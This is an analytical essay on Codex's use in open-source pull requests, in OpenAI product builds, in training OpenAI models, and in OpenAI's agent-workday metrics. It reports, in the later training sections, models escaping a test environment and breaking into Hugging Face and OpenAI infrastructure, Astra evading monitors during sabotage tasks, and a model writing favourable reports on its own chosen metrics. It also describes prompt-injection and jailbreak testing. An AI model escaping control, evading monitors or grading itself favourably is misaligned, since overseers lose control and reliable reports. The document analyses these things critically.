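Researchers have had more success counting Codex's work on other people's projects, because pull requests from the cloud version are comparatively easy to recognize. Most of these researchers use the dataset from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents from 116,211 repositories, up to 1 August 2025. Codex made about 87 percent of the pull requests, even though OpenAI had released the cloud version only eleven weeks before that date.

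Li and colleagues also prepared a smaller set of pull requests, with reviews and comments, from repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). Codex was the source of 21,799 of its 33,596 pull requests, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026).

Project owners merge most of what Codex submits. Willison searched GitHub on 1 October 2025 and found 1.9 million pull requests from the cloud version, of which owners had merged 84 percent. Amplifying's *OpenAI Codex* (2026), a page from a site that tracks coding agents, reports a similar rate of 85.8 percent for 2.1 million pull requests over the eight weeks ending on 25 October 2026.

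The merge rate does not show that five in six of Codex's changes pass inspection. Codex opens pull requests through the account of the developer who launched it, as *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains, and that developer often also owns the project. Only 24.2 percent of the agents' pull requests in AIDev's smaller set received a formal review. Amplifying sampled 120 Codex pull requests that owners merged in August 2026 and found a median time of 8 minutes from opening to merging. In many of these cases, people must have been accepting work they had requested themselves. Users of the cloud version also see the result before they open a pull request, so they can discard the worst attempts without leaving a record.

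The rate falls when researchers correct for some of this. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) includes only those AIDev pull requests that drew a review or comment from someone other than their creator. Owners accepted 77.9 percent of the 2,002 from Codex, and between 61.6 and 74.5 percent of those from each of the other four agents.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues took a different approach. They studied Python projects with more than 100 stars, whose owners had merged 5,451 of 6,057 Codex pull requests, or 90 percent. Some projects merge almost everything, and a single one with hundreds of Codex pull requests can pull the average up. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model in which the chance of a merge depends on three things:

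log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + effect of the agent + effect of the period + effect of the repository

Here p is the probability that the owner merges the pull request. With the repository effect set to its average, the model's estimate of p for Codex is 73.5 percent. Much of Codex's raw success came from projects that were unusually likely to merge its work. People's pull requests had a merge rate of about 85 percent in the same study, but that appears to be a raw figure, so it isn't comparable with 73.5 percent.

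In Vaughan's summary of the Khosravani and Mockus census, new features made up 43 percent of the pull requests from Codex and similar agents, compared with 29.4 percent of those from people. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues concluded that agents mostly do repetitive, well-structured work. Both findings can be right, because many new features are small and routine. Khosravani and Mockus warn that the mix of work depends on how people deploy an agent and how researchers detect it, so it may be a poor measure of what the agent can do.

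Codex does better on some jobs than others. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports a 92 percent acceptance rate for Codex's documentation work and, across the agents, higher rates for maintenance than for new features and bug fixes. Kiln's developers merged a narrow Codex change to the test configuration within about a day, after it had passed all 14 automated checks, but the pull request whose author "had to fix a lot" stayed open for about five weeks before they closed it unfinished.

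Agents' work holds up fairly well once owners have merged it. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people. Most differences in size and amount of discussion were small, and the agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce a bug, or slightly less likely. The comparison doesn't cover changes that owners rejected or the harder work they never gave to an agent.

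By the time Embiricos spoke, outsiders were merging Codex's changes by the hundred thousand, which makes his claim plausible. The typical project still relied far less on agents. Popescu and colleagues cite an estimate that agents opened about 10 percent of public pull requests on GitHub in 2025. Labels that mark agent work miss a lot of it, but even so the Codex team must have been far ahead of most programmers in using agents.

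### A product with no hand-written code

Other teams at OpenAI make a closer comparison, and Lopopolo's team went furthest. In late August 2025 it started from an empty repository with a rule that no engineer would write any code by hand. Codex wrote the product, tests, documentation, internal tools and even the first AGENTS.md file. Five months later, the repository contained about a million lines, and the team, which had grown from three engineers to seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Lopopolo doesn't say what the product does, but hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used it and some outsiders were testing it.

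Codex wrote 100 percent of the code because the team had decided that it would. When Codex failed at something, the engineers worked out what it lacked and had Codex build that, even where writing the missing code themselves might have been quicker. The interesting result is that the team could keep to this rule and still produce something people used every day.

Progress was slow at first because Codex had too little to work with, so the engineers worked on its environment. They broke large goals into pieces, and when human testing became the bottleneck, they made it possible for each agent to start its own copy of the app, operate it through a browser and read its logs. They tried putting all their instructions into one big AGENTS.md file, but it crowded out the task and soon went out of date, so they cut it to about 100 lines that point to more detailed documents.

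The team also organized the code into strict layers, each allowed to depend only on certain others. Linters, programs that check code for broken rules, enforce this, and their error messages include instructions for the agent to fix the problem. Lopopolo says a company would normally wait until it had hundreds of engineers to be this strict. His team needed the rules early because Codex copies whatever patterns it finds in a repository, including bad ones. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Later they wrote their preferences down as rules and scheduled Codex to look for violations.

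People still chose the priorities, turned users' comments into requirements and checked the results. They didn't have to review pull requests, and agents often merged their own. The Codex team is more cautious with its core agent, probably because a bad change there reaches millions of users, while one to an internal beta annoys some colleagues.

Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand. His figures allow a rough check. At his average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, 1,500 pull requests represent about 430 engineer-days, so a million lines come to some 2,300 per engineer-day. At a tenth of that speed, each engineer would have written about 230 lines a day for months. That is fast for finished code, so the estimate may even understate the time saved on this project.

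But a human team would probably not have written a million lines. Lopopolo mentions that Codex sometimes rewrote functions that public packages already provide, because the agent could work more easily with code it could inspect, whereas people would have used the packages. The time Codex saved depends on how long people would have taken to build an equally good product in their own way, and Lopopolo doesn't estimate that.

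He acknowledges that nobody has seen whether the design of such a codebase stays coherent over years, and he warns readers not to assume that Codex could do as much in another repository without a similar investment.

### The Sora app for Android

The second project had a more ordinary aim, which was to build an Android app for Sora, OpenAI's video generator. OpenAI had already released Sora for iPhones but had only a small internal prototype for Android. *How we used Codex to build Sora for Android in 28 days* (Hum and Marsan, 2025) describes how four engineers built the app between 8 October and 5 November 2025. OpenAI's employees could try a version after 18 days, and the public release followed 10 days later. The app reached first place in Google's Play Store on launch day and, by the company's figures, had a crash-free rate of 99.9 percent.

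Hum and Marsan estimate that Codex wrote 85 percent of the app's code. The engineers first wrote the module structure, navigation, login and basic network connections by hand, then a few complete features as examples for Codex to imitate. Codex's work was unreliable when they asked for a settings screen with almost no context, and much better when they asked for one that followed the patterns of an existing screen. The quality of Codex's code therefore depended on the hand-written 15 percent, which mattered more than its size suggests.

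The iPhone app helped just as much. The engineers gave Codex access to the code for the app and for Sora's servers, so much of the job became translating Swift, the iPhone's usual programming language, into Kotlin, its Android counterpart. The rules for handling data and the messages to the servers could stay the same. Because Codex could read a finished version, it didn't have to work out what the product should do.

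Out of curiosity, the team tried simply telling Codex to build the Android app from the iPhone code. The resulting app technically worked but was unreliable and unpleasant to use, and the engineers soon gave up on this approach. For anything complicated, they first had Codex explain how the existing code worked and corrected its misunderstandings. They then agreed on a written plan and let Codex carry it out step by step. Codex couldn't see the app running on a phone, so people had to notice when scrolling felt wrong or a screen was confusing.

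At the busiest point, the engineers often had several sessions running at once and always had something waiting for review. The work had come to involve so little typing that one of them, Marsan, could carry on after shattering his wrist in a bike race partway through the project. He dictated to Codex from then on, according to Every's *OpenAI Gave Us a Glimpse Into Their AI Coding Playbook* (2025).

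Hum and Marsan were proud of the app's architecture and said they had invested in making it maintainable. OpenAI withdrew Sora in April 2026, less than six months after the Android release, which left little time to see whether they had succeeded.

### What the project accounts leave out

Neither team had a comparison group. Nobody built the Sora app again without Codex, using the same engineers and starting from the same iPhone code. Hum and Marsan say that such an app would typically take many engineers several months, but this wasn't a typical project. They kept the team small because of Fred Brooks's observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Four strong engineers with a finished product to copy and an urgent deadline might have been unusually fast without any AI. Controlled experiments on programming speed compare work done with and without AI, though usually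 on much smaller tasks.

The estimates also come from the people who did the work, and no outsider has estimated how much time Codex saved on either project. An engineer who spent five months directing agents knows how long the work took, but has to guess how long it would have taken without them.

Above all, OpenAI chose which projects to write about. The failures that Lopopolo, Hum and Marsan admit to, such as the overgrown AGENTS.md file and the attempt to build Sora from a single prompt, were early missteps in projects that went on to succeed. Other teams at OpenAI may have tried the same methods and gone back to writing code by hand, or abandoned a product because nobody could untangle what the agents had written. OpenAI hasn't published anything that shows whether the share of teams that succeed like this is closer to one in two or one in twenty. Other companies would be sensible to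 copy the methods at the first rate, but most would waste their money at the second.

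## Codex's part in training OpenAI's models

An agent can build the Codex harness, Lopopolo's internal product and the Sora app by writing code, because all three are ordinary programs. Writing code isn't enough to build a model, which also has to be trained. People and agents write the code for a training run, but this code only controls how the network's numbers change, and researchers usually have to run it to find out whether the resulting model is any good. An agent could write all of that code and still contribute little to the ideas and data that make one model better than another.

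The claim that Codex helps make the model is stronger than the claim that it writes the app around the model, and it would matter more. Fixing the harness doesn't change the model, but when Codex improves a training run, the next model may be better at everything Codex does, including helping to make the model after that. If this happened repeatedly with little human work, it would be recursive self-improvement.

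### From data to users

Suppose the engineer who wanted Codex to ask before deleting a file decided to change the model instead of the harness. She couldn't insert a rule into the network, so she would have to train the behaviour into it.

She would start with data, here a set of tasks in which an agent might delete a file. In some tasks the user clearly wants the file gone, and in others it is the only copy of someone's work. (A model trained from scratch also needs an enormous amount of text to learn language and programming from.) She would then need training code that has many copies of the agent attempt these tasks, scores each attempt, and adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

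The training run takes place on GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Somebody has to watch it because machines fail and the scores can reward the wrong behavior. For example, if asking for permission always earned points, the agent would learn to ask before every action. Afterwards, the researcher would evaluate the model on new tasks to see whether it asks at the right moments and whether it has got worse at anything else. OpenAI then has to serve the model to users, which means adapting the harness to it and finding enough GPUs to keep up with demand.

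*Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how agents contribute to its research, describes much the same process and warns that a failure at any point can hold up the rest. It also uses a list of research activities by the research group Epoch AI, which starts with two activities that come before work on the data: deciding what to work on and designing the idea. In the example, the engineer had done both before she opened Codex.

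According to Embiricos, Codex was already writing much of the training code in December 2025, but its monitoring of training runs was still experimental. At least one researcher, Aidan McLaughlin, was also using it to check his hypotheses about training data much more quickly. OpenAI's *From hypothesis to dashboard in an hour* (2026) reports that he had Codex turn the data into interactive displays, and that some of the patterns he found led to new training techniques.

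### What Codex did for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex was "instrumental in creating itself". Training produces usable versions of a model along the way, and OpenAI explained that its staff used early versions to improve the training and support the deployment of later ones. This is probably why it called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model to help create itself, even though Codex had already been writing training software in December.

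The work on the training run is the most important part of the claim, because it could have changed the model. The research team used Codex to monitor and debug the run, track patterns throughout training, and analyse the quality of the model's interactions. Codex also proposed fixes, which suggests that researchers decided which ones to adopt. It built applications that let researchers see how the new model's behaviour differed from that of earlier models, and they had to judge whether the differences were improvements. OpenAI didn't describe any particular bug or fix, so it is impossible to tell whether Codex's help was essential to the run or only a minor convenience.

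According to OpenAI, while a limited group was testing GPT-5.3-Codex, one researcher wanted to know how much more work it did per turn, meaning each response to a user. The model came up with several simple classifiers based on regular expressions, which are patterns for finding particular wording in text. The classifiers estimated how often the agent asked for clarification, how often users reacted well or badly, and how far each task had progressed. The model then ran them on all the session logs and wrote a report concluding that users were happier and that the agent got more done per turn with fewer questions.

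The researcher chose the question and had to decide whether to believe the answer. The second decision was not trivial, because a pattern that counts "thanks" as a good reaction would also count "thanks, but it's still broken". The model had also chosen the measures of its own progress, applied them and written up a favourable result. Even if it wasn't biased, a crude measure can be wrong in either direction, and somebody would have to read a sample of the logs to find out.

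A data scientist had test data with many results that seemed to make no sense, because the new model behaved so differently from its predecessors. The data scientist thought OpenAI's usual dashboards weren't good enough and worked with GPT-5.3-Codex on new data pipelines and charts. Codex then summarized thousands of data points in under three minutes, and the data scientist analysed the results with it.

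The remaining uses were at the serving stage. Engineers used Codex to adapt the harness to the new model. When users began to encounter strange faults, engineers had Codex look for errors in how the harness assembled the model's prompt. They also had it investigate low cache hit rates, which meant that the servers were often failing to reuse earlier computation. In these cases people noticed the problem and decided it was worth investigating, and Codex found the cause.

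During the launch, GPT-5.3-Codex also scaled clusters of GPUs up and down as traffic changed. This is the only use OpenAI described without mentioning a person who requested or checked each piece of work, though somebody must have given the model control of the clusters and presumably set limits. It is also one of the less remarkable uses. Having a language model do this was new, but cloud companies have long sold software that adds and removes servers by fixed rules.

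Fixing a cache or adding GPUs makes an existing model cheaper or faster to run, but it doesn't help create the model. The analysis of test data might have influenced later training, but OpenAI didn't say it did. It reported nothing about Codex choosing or producing training data, and it credited the underlying advances to research projects that took months or years. The case that Codex built itself therefore depends almost entirely on the monitoring, debugging and proposed fixes during the training run.

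### Whether it built itself

Ars Technica objected the same day to headlines saying that "Codex built itself", noting that OpenAI had made no such claim. The Decoder, a technology news site, and PCMag were more careful and used the word "helped" in their headlines. In *OpenAI's Newest GPT Model Helped to Build Itself*, PCMag added that the model had suggested refinements throughout its own development but was not the primary tool. In *OpenAI's Latest AI Was Created Using "Itself," Company Claims*, which was labelled "Creation Myth", Landymore asked whether the singularity was upon us.

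Ars Technica's best argument was that other software companies already used AI for similar work, and nobody said their products had built themselves. For decades, programmers have also used compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a computer can run, to compile new versions of the same compilers. The old compiler is needed to create the new one, but people wrote the improvements. On this view, GPT-5.3-Codex was a good tool that its developers used while making it.

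The compiler comparison is imperfect because a compiler follows fixed rules and can't propose a new fix. A defender of OpenAI's wording could also accept that the tasks were ordinary but argue that they were special because they were part of training a model. Codex stays the same when a bank uses it to find a bug in a payment system, but when OpenAI's researchers use an early version of a model to find a bug in its training, the finished model comes out different. A serious bug can waste a lot of computing time or spoil the result, so an agent that caught one could have affected the model more than some of the researchers did, even if finding it took only ordinary debugging skill.

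Ars Technica was right about "built itself", because people chose the goals and methods and, as far as OpenAI's examples show, decided what to do with Codex's findings. But Codex's help could still have been important, even though it resembled ordinary software work. It would be fair to call the model's early versions "instrumental" if the model would have been noticeably later or worse without them, but OpenAI didn't estimate the difference in timing or quality. It said that the team was "blown away" and that many researchers and engineers described their jobs as fundamentally different from two months earlier, around the time Embiricos was calling the monitoring experimental. These impressions don't show how much Codex contributed to the model.

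### Models that supervise training

According to OpenAI, agents in its research organization mostly wrote research and infrastructure code in January 2026. By August they were doing more of every kind of research work, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". But it said that people still set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

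OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, three days before that report. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, said the company had used more than 100,000 GPUs to train it, according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training. Axios paraphrases this statement without naming a speaker. Neither the main text of OpenAI's launch post nor the section on data and training in its safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), mentions it.

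The word "first" is puzzling, because OpenAI had already said that Codex monitored the GPT-5.3-Codex run in February. If supervising means monitoring, OpenAI apparently didn't consider Codex's role in February significant, which would support Ars Technica's reading of that announcement.

Supervising could also mean grading, which would give the other models much more influence. In the example of the deleted file, a simple program can check whether the file still exists, but judging whether the agent asked a sensible question is harder to automate that way. Another model can read the attempt and score it. The model in training then learns whatever the grader rewards, including behaviour it rewards by mistake. OpenAI attributes part of Astra's better behaviour to improvements in grading during reinforcement learning, which makes this meaning plausible, but it doesn't say how much of the grading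 other models did.

The system card is clearer about a model's contribution to the training data. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker, to strengthen its models against prompt injection, in which text such as a web page contains instructions meant to hijack an agent. Astra trained against GPT-Red's attacks, and the share of indirect prompt injections it resisted rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent. GPT-Red also supplied the attacks for that test, so the result might partly reflect familiarity with one attacker. OpenAI separately tested Astra on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules. Half of these prompts came from an attacker that had produced no training data, and Astra still refused most of those.

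GPT-Red isn't Codex, but Codex contributed indirectly to the evaluation of Astra. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal Codex tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks that staff give Codex can therefore be used to test the model that replaces the one they are using.

Outsiders could test whether Astra was capable of such work. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, had early access and used more than 20 billion tokens on practical projects, including one that trained a program to play a complicated board game. It found that Astra could monitor its own runs, start and stop them in waves, build benchmarks and keep to a budget. It put the cost at about $100 for two days, and compared the work to that of a junior engineer paid $200 to $1,000 a day. These projects were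 tiny compared with training Astra, so they show that the model could do this kind of work but not how much of it OpenAI had handed over. Latent Space concluded that Astra could automate much of OpenAI's AI engineering, which is narrower than automating its research.

People could still stop training runs, and did so that summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. It held back some larger runs, meant for future versions of Astra, for longer, and restarted one on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. Automated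 monitoring of Astra now pages people who can stop the work. But Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to do so during certain sabotage tasks, so people can't rely on always being paged.

People can also choose to review a model's work later. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman described how OpenAI used one of its models to help design its AI chip, Jalapeño. With a month left before a deadline, the team chose to get more optimizations from the model instead of studying the ones it had already made, and read the changes afterwards. Some were ideas the team had listed but would never have had time to try.

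Brockman said the team could do this because it had designed the whole system so that software could verify the changes. When training a model, though, researchers can test whether the code runs but can't prove that a change to the data or the grading will produce a model that behaves as they want. If they let an agent make such changes for a month before reading them, they would have to rely on evaluations of the finished model to find any problems.

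OpenAI doesn't appear to have made a similar claim about GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The headings in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* cover professional work, computer use, coding, cybersecurity, safety and price, and none concerns how other models helped with the training. Other models probably helped at least as much as they had with GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, but OpenAI likely no longer considered their help worth announcing to customers.

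## OpenAI's measurements of agent work inside the company

OpenAI has published far more about how much its staff use agents than about what agents contributed to any one model. It released a paper on Codex usage in June 2026, an account of its research organization in September and an update to that account in November.

Most of OpenAI's figures measure the inputs to agents' work. Suppose the engineer who wants to train Codex to ask before it deletes a file hands more of the job to agents. The inputs are the hours they run and the computing power they use, and the outputs are the code they write and the experiments they run. She could double both without getting the result she wants, which is a model that asks at the right moments.

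### From chatbots to agents

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, June 2026) compares people with personal accounts, people with company accounts and OpenAI's own workers, using data up to 11 June 2026. Automated classifiers sorted the requests, so the researchers didn't read them. The paper treats ChatGPT as a chatbot and Codex as an agent, though it acknowledges some overlap. In the last week of the data, 60.3 percent of Codex turns used an outside tool such as a command shell, as did 21.9 percent of ChatGPT turns.

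| Group | Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Company accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI workers | nearly all | 99.8% |

The 99.8 percent figure is less impressive than it looks, because an agent generates many tokens while running commands and editing files, whereas a chatbot mostly answers questions. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT ten questions and gives Codex one long job could easily use nearly all her tokens that day on Codex.

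The paper's most quoted growth figure, a 137-fold increase in non-developers using Codex between August 2025 and June 2026, covers only people with personal accounts outside OpenAI. According to the technology site The Next Web, the increase was 189-fold in other organizations and 12-fold inside OpenAI. In August 2025 Codex was a new tool for programmers, so few other people used it. OpenAI later released desktop apps and opened Codex to free accounts. Even after this growth, fewer than one in a hundred active personal users had used Codex in the previous four weeks.

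Johnston and colleagues also found that people were giving Codex longer tasks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of personal Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1 to 25.6 percent. As Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) pointed out, a model estimated these times from a 0.1 percent sample of users who had let OpenAI train on their data. The estimates cover the tasks people requested, whether or not Codex completed them. Part of the rise may reflect heavier use, since somebody who makes 200 requests a month is more likely to include one very long task than somebody who makes five.

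Every number in the paper comes from OpenAI, which sells Codex. All six authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, and the two whose main posts are at universities worked on the paper as paid contractors. I would be surprised if the basic counts were wrong, since they come from logs. But only OpenAI has those logs, so outsiders can't rerun the classifiers on the same requests, and OpenAI chose which measures to publish. The paper acknowledges that OpenAI's workers are unrepresentative because they have no usage limits, know the models well and got training in using Codex.

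### How OpenAI counts an agent-workday

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that by mid-August 2026 its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. If ten researchers each work one day and their agents run for a total of 248 hours, that is 31 agent-workdays, or 3.1 for each human workday. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) converts this ratio to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday and stresses that it measures running time, not productivity. An agent that runs all day and all night adds three agent-workdays, so OpenAI's figure is what you would get if each researcher had slightly more than one agent running nonstop.

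Reporters have found the unit confusing. Kahn (2026) opened his Fortune article, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, by writing that agents produce more than three days of research output for each day people work. OpenAI had not said how much the agents achieved in that time.

In the June paper, Johnston and colleagues measured how long agents ran by adding up the time between each request to the model and its response. They included gaps of up to 30 minutes, when a tool might be working, and removed longer ones because the agent was usually paused or waiting for its user. An agent that waits 25 minutes for a set of tests to finish is therefore counted as running for 25 minutes. Agents running at the same time are counted separately. OpenAI doesn't say whether it measured running time the same way in September.

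Effort measured by runtime falls when agents get faster. If a new model did every job in half the time and researchers gave it the same jobs, the figure would drop from 3.1 to 1.55 even though the same work got done.

Agent use also varied widely around the average. In June the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours a day, while an employee at the 99th percentile had them running for about 71 hours. Spending within the research organization was similarly uneven in August, when the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent time a day and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. A typical researcher therefore probably had much less than 3.1 agent-workdays of help. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

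OpenAI calculates the dollar amounts from the prices it charges customers, not from what it spends to run the agents. The amounts can rise because researchers do more with agents or because they switch to a more expensive model. In OpenAI's chart, as Willison (2026) described it, the median researcher's use stayed close to zero through February, reached about $150 a day in June and jumped to about $600 by late August. His best guess was that the jump came after staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

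That chart shows that the typical OpenAI researcher was barely using agents last winter, when Embiricos said that Codex was building Codex and OpenAI made its early-February claim about GPT-5.3-Codex. The people who trained that model may have used agents much more, and an agent can find an important bug with only a few dollars' worth of tokens. Still, the chart makes it less likely that agents had already changed research across the company.

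Use has kept growing quickly. In October, Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimated the trend for Epoch AI, and OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, fits it well. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports from the update that the median researcher's use was worth $2,400 a day in October and the 90th percentile's was worth $23,000. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), average runtime had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four simultaneous agents. The Codex team had described this way of working in February, so the rest of the research organization seems to have caught up in about eight months.

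### More code and more experiments

OpenAI said in September that its researchers were contributing code faster. It included a chart but gave no number in the text. It acknowledged that the amount of code is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how closely it tracks research progress.

Running experiments is closer to a research organization's purpose. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The number rose as Codex spread, but OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot during that time. If a researcher ran five experiments a week last year and runs eight now, her agents may be setting up the extra three, or she may have had to wait for GPUs last year.

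August was also an unusual month. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure environments because early evidence suggested the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, enough to offset about 85 percent of the decline. If some of those other models were smaller, researchers could have fitted more experiments onto the same chips, and the record would partly reflect experiments that each used less compute. OpenAI doesn't report the size of the experiments, or how many led to a change it adopted in a major training run.

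There is better evidence that agents have reduced researchers' need to ask colleagues for technical help. Researchers now post less often in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams such questions, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they ask them instead. Attendance has also fallen at the office hours where several teams helped people fix their experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. This suggests the agents' answers were usually good enough.

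### What a day of agent work is worth

To turn agent time into an estimate of how much more work gets done, one needs to know what the time is worth. Call the value of an agent-workday v, as a fraction of a human workday. If agents take up none of a researcher's own time, each human workday in August yielded

1 + 3.1v

days of work. With v = 0.2, that is 1.62 days. With v = 1, it is 4.1. The same 3.1 could describe an organization that gets 62 percent more done or one that gets four times as much done.

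Agents also take up people's time. If a researcher spends 30 percent of her day writing requests and checking the results, the total becomes 0.7 + 3.1v, or 1.32 days at v = 0.2. If v is below about 0.1, she would get more done without agents.

The value of v can also be greater than 1. An agent that takes half an hour to do a job that would take a person four hours does the work of eight people while it runs. But an agent that watches a training run for twelve hours might only save someone a few glances at a dashboard. The average v depends on the mix of jobs, and it may fall as researchers start more agents, since they presumably gave agents the most useful jobs first. If v was 0.2 in August and the agent time added by October was worth nothing, the average would have dropped to about 0.11 and the total would still be 1.62.

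OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an estimate of v. It has published success rates, which are relevant but measure something else. In September it said that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention over the previous six months. The November update counts only successes without any intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
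|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the table may overstate how much the models improved. If an engineer learns that Codex is bad at a certain kind of job and stops assigning it, the success rate will go up.

The rates also vary by type of work. EconoTimes reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs models and serves them to users. These rates measure something different from the share of code written by agents. If an agent gets stuck and rewrites the code after a person explains what went wrong, it has written all of the code but still counts as having failed to do the job unaided.

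To calculate v from success rates, OpenAI would have to compare the human hours that successful tasks would have taken with the hours agents spent on all tasks, including failures. It already estimates the human hours and records the agent hours. The result would be rough and would overstate the value of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, but it would be much more informative than runtime alone.

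The nearest thing to direct evidence is a survey of 101 people in the November update. The median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. If we take this literally, a team of six with agents gets as much done as a team of ten without them. Using October's runtime,

0.6 × (1 + 5.7v) = 1

which gives v ≈ 0.12, and about 1.67 days of work for each human workday.

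I wouldn't put much weight on this number. The question was hypothetical, and people may be bad at guessing how they would manage without a tool they use all day. Respondents may also have imagined falling back on older agents instead of having none, so their answers would exclude the value of those older agents. But a team that spends much of its time waiting for GPUs could lose 40 percent of its people and much less than 40 percent of its output, in which case the calculation would overstate the agents' value. The same respondents would give up only 30 percent of their team's computing power, so they seem to regard it as scarcer than colleagues. Still, the survey suggests that people who use these agents constantly value an agent-workday at far less than a day of a colleague's time.

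### Whether the models got better faster

More work would matter to OpenAI mainly because it leads to better models. Alongside code and experiments, the November update's list of outputs includes one measure of model quality, "OpenAI ECI". This is apparently a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. A faster rise in such an index would be a real result, but OpenAI would still have to show that agents caused it, since more computing power and better human ideas would raise it too.

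The update also contains interviews with researchers, who went further in crediting Codex than the previous day's launch announcement for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to The Rundown AI, the interviewees credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining is the initial training on text, and a good idea there can improve everything the model does. This is the clearest statement so far that Codex contributed ideas to a model as well as labour. It would be stronger if OpenAI had described the insights and explained who recognized that they were good. The interviewees also complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", so people were probably still rejecting many of the agents' suggestions.

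For comparison, The Rundown AI describes an outside assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate can't be applied to OpenAI. But METR inferred AI's contribution from the improvement in the models, so it didn't have to guess what an hour of agent time is worth.

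### The automated research intern

Jungco reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a deadline of September 2026 for an AI assistant that could do research at the level of an intern, and one of March 2028 for a system that could do more of a researcher's job. On 6 September 2026 the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It used the term "research intern" to mean an AI system that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, "including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days".

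Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded itself. It also pointed out how limited the definition is, since it covers well-defined tasks that a person steers and that last days instead of months.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have weakened its definition of the intern at the last moment. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), published in MIT Technology Review in March, had already described the intern as a system for tasks that would take a person a few days. A bigger problem is that the definition doesn't specify a success rate. A system that completes one in ten of these tasks would meet it, as would one that completes nine in ten, but only the second would be much use as an intern.

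The published evidence also doesn't show that the system meets the definition. The longest tasks whose success OpenAI discusses in the text of its September post would take a person four to eight hours, and most of the successes needed help. Even in October, agents finished only about a third of such tasks without help. The definition allows human direction, so needing help doesn't disqualify the system. I suspect OpenAI's agents sometimes complete tasks that would take a researcher a few days, which is enough to meet the goal as written, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't show whether they do so reliably.

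OpenAI has a commercial reason to present its own results favorably. *The work now within reach*, its essay about what businesses can do with its products, repeats the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays as an example of how more capable models make more work worth doing.

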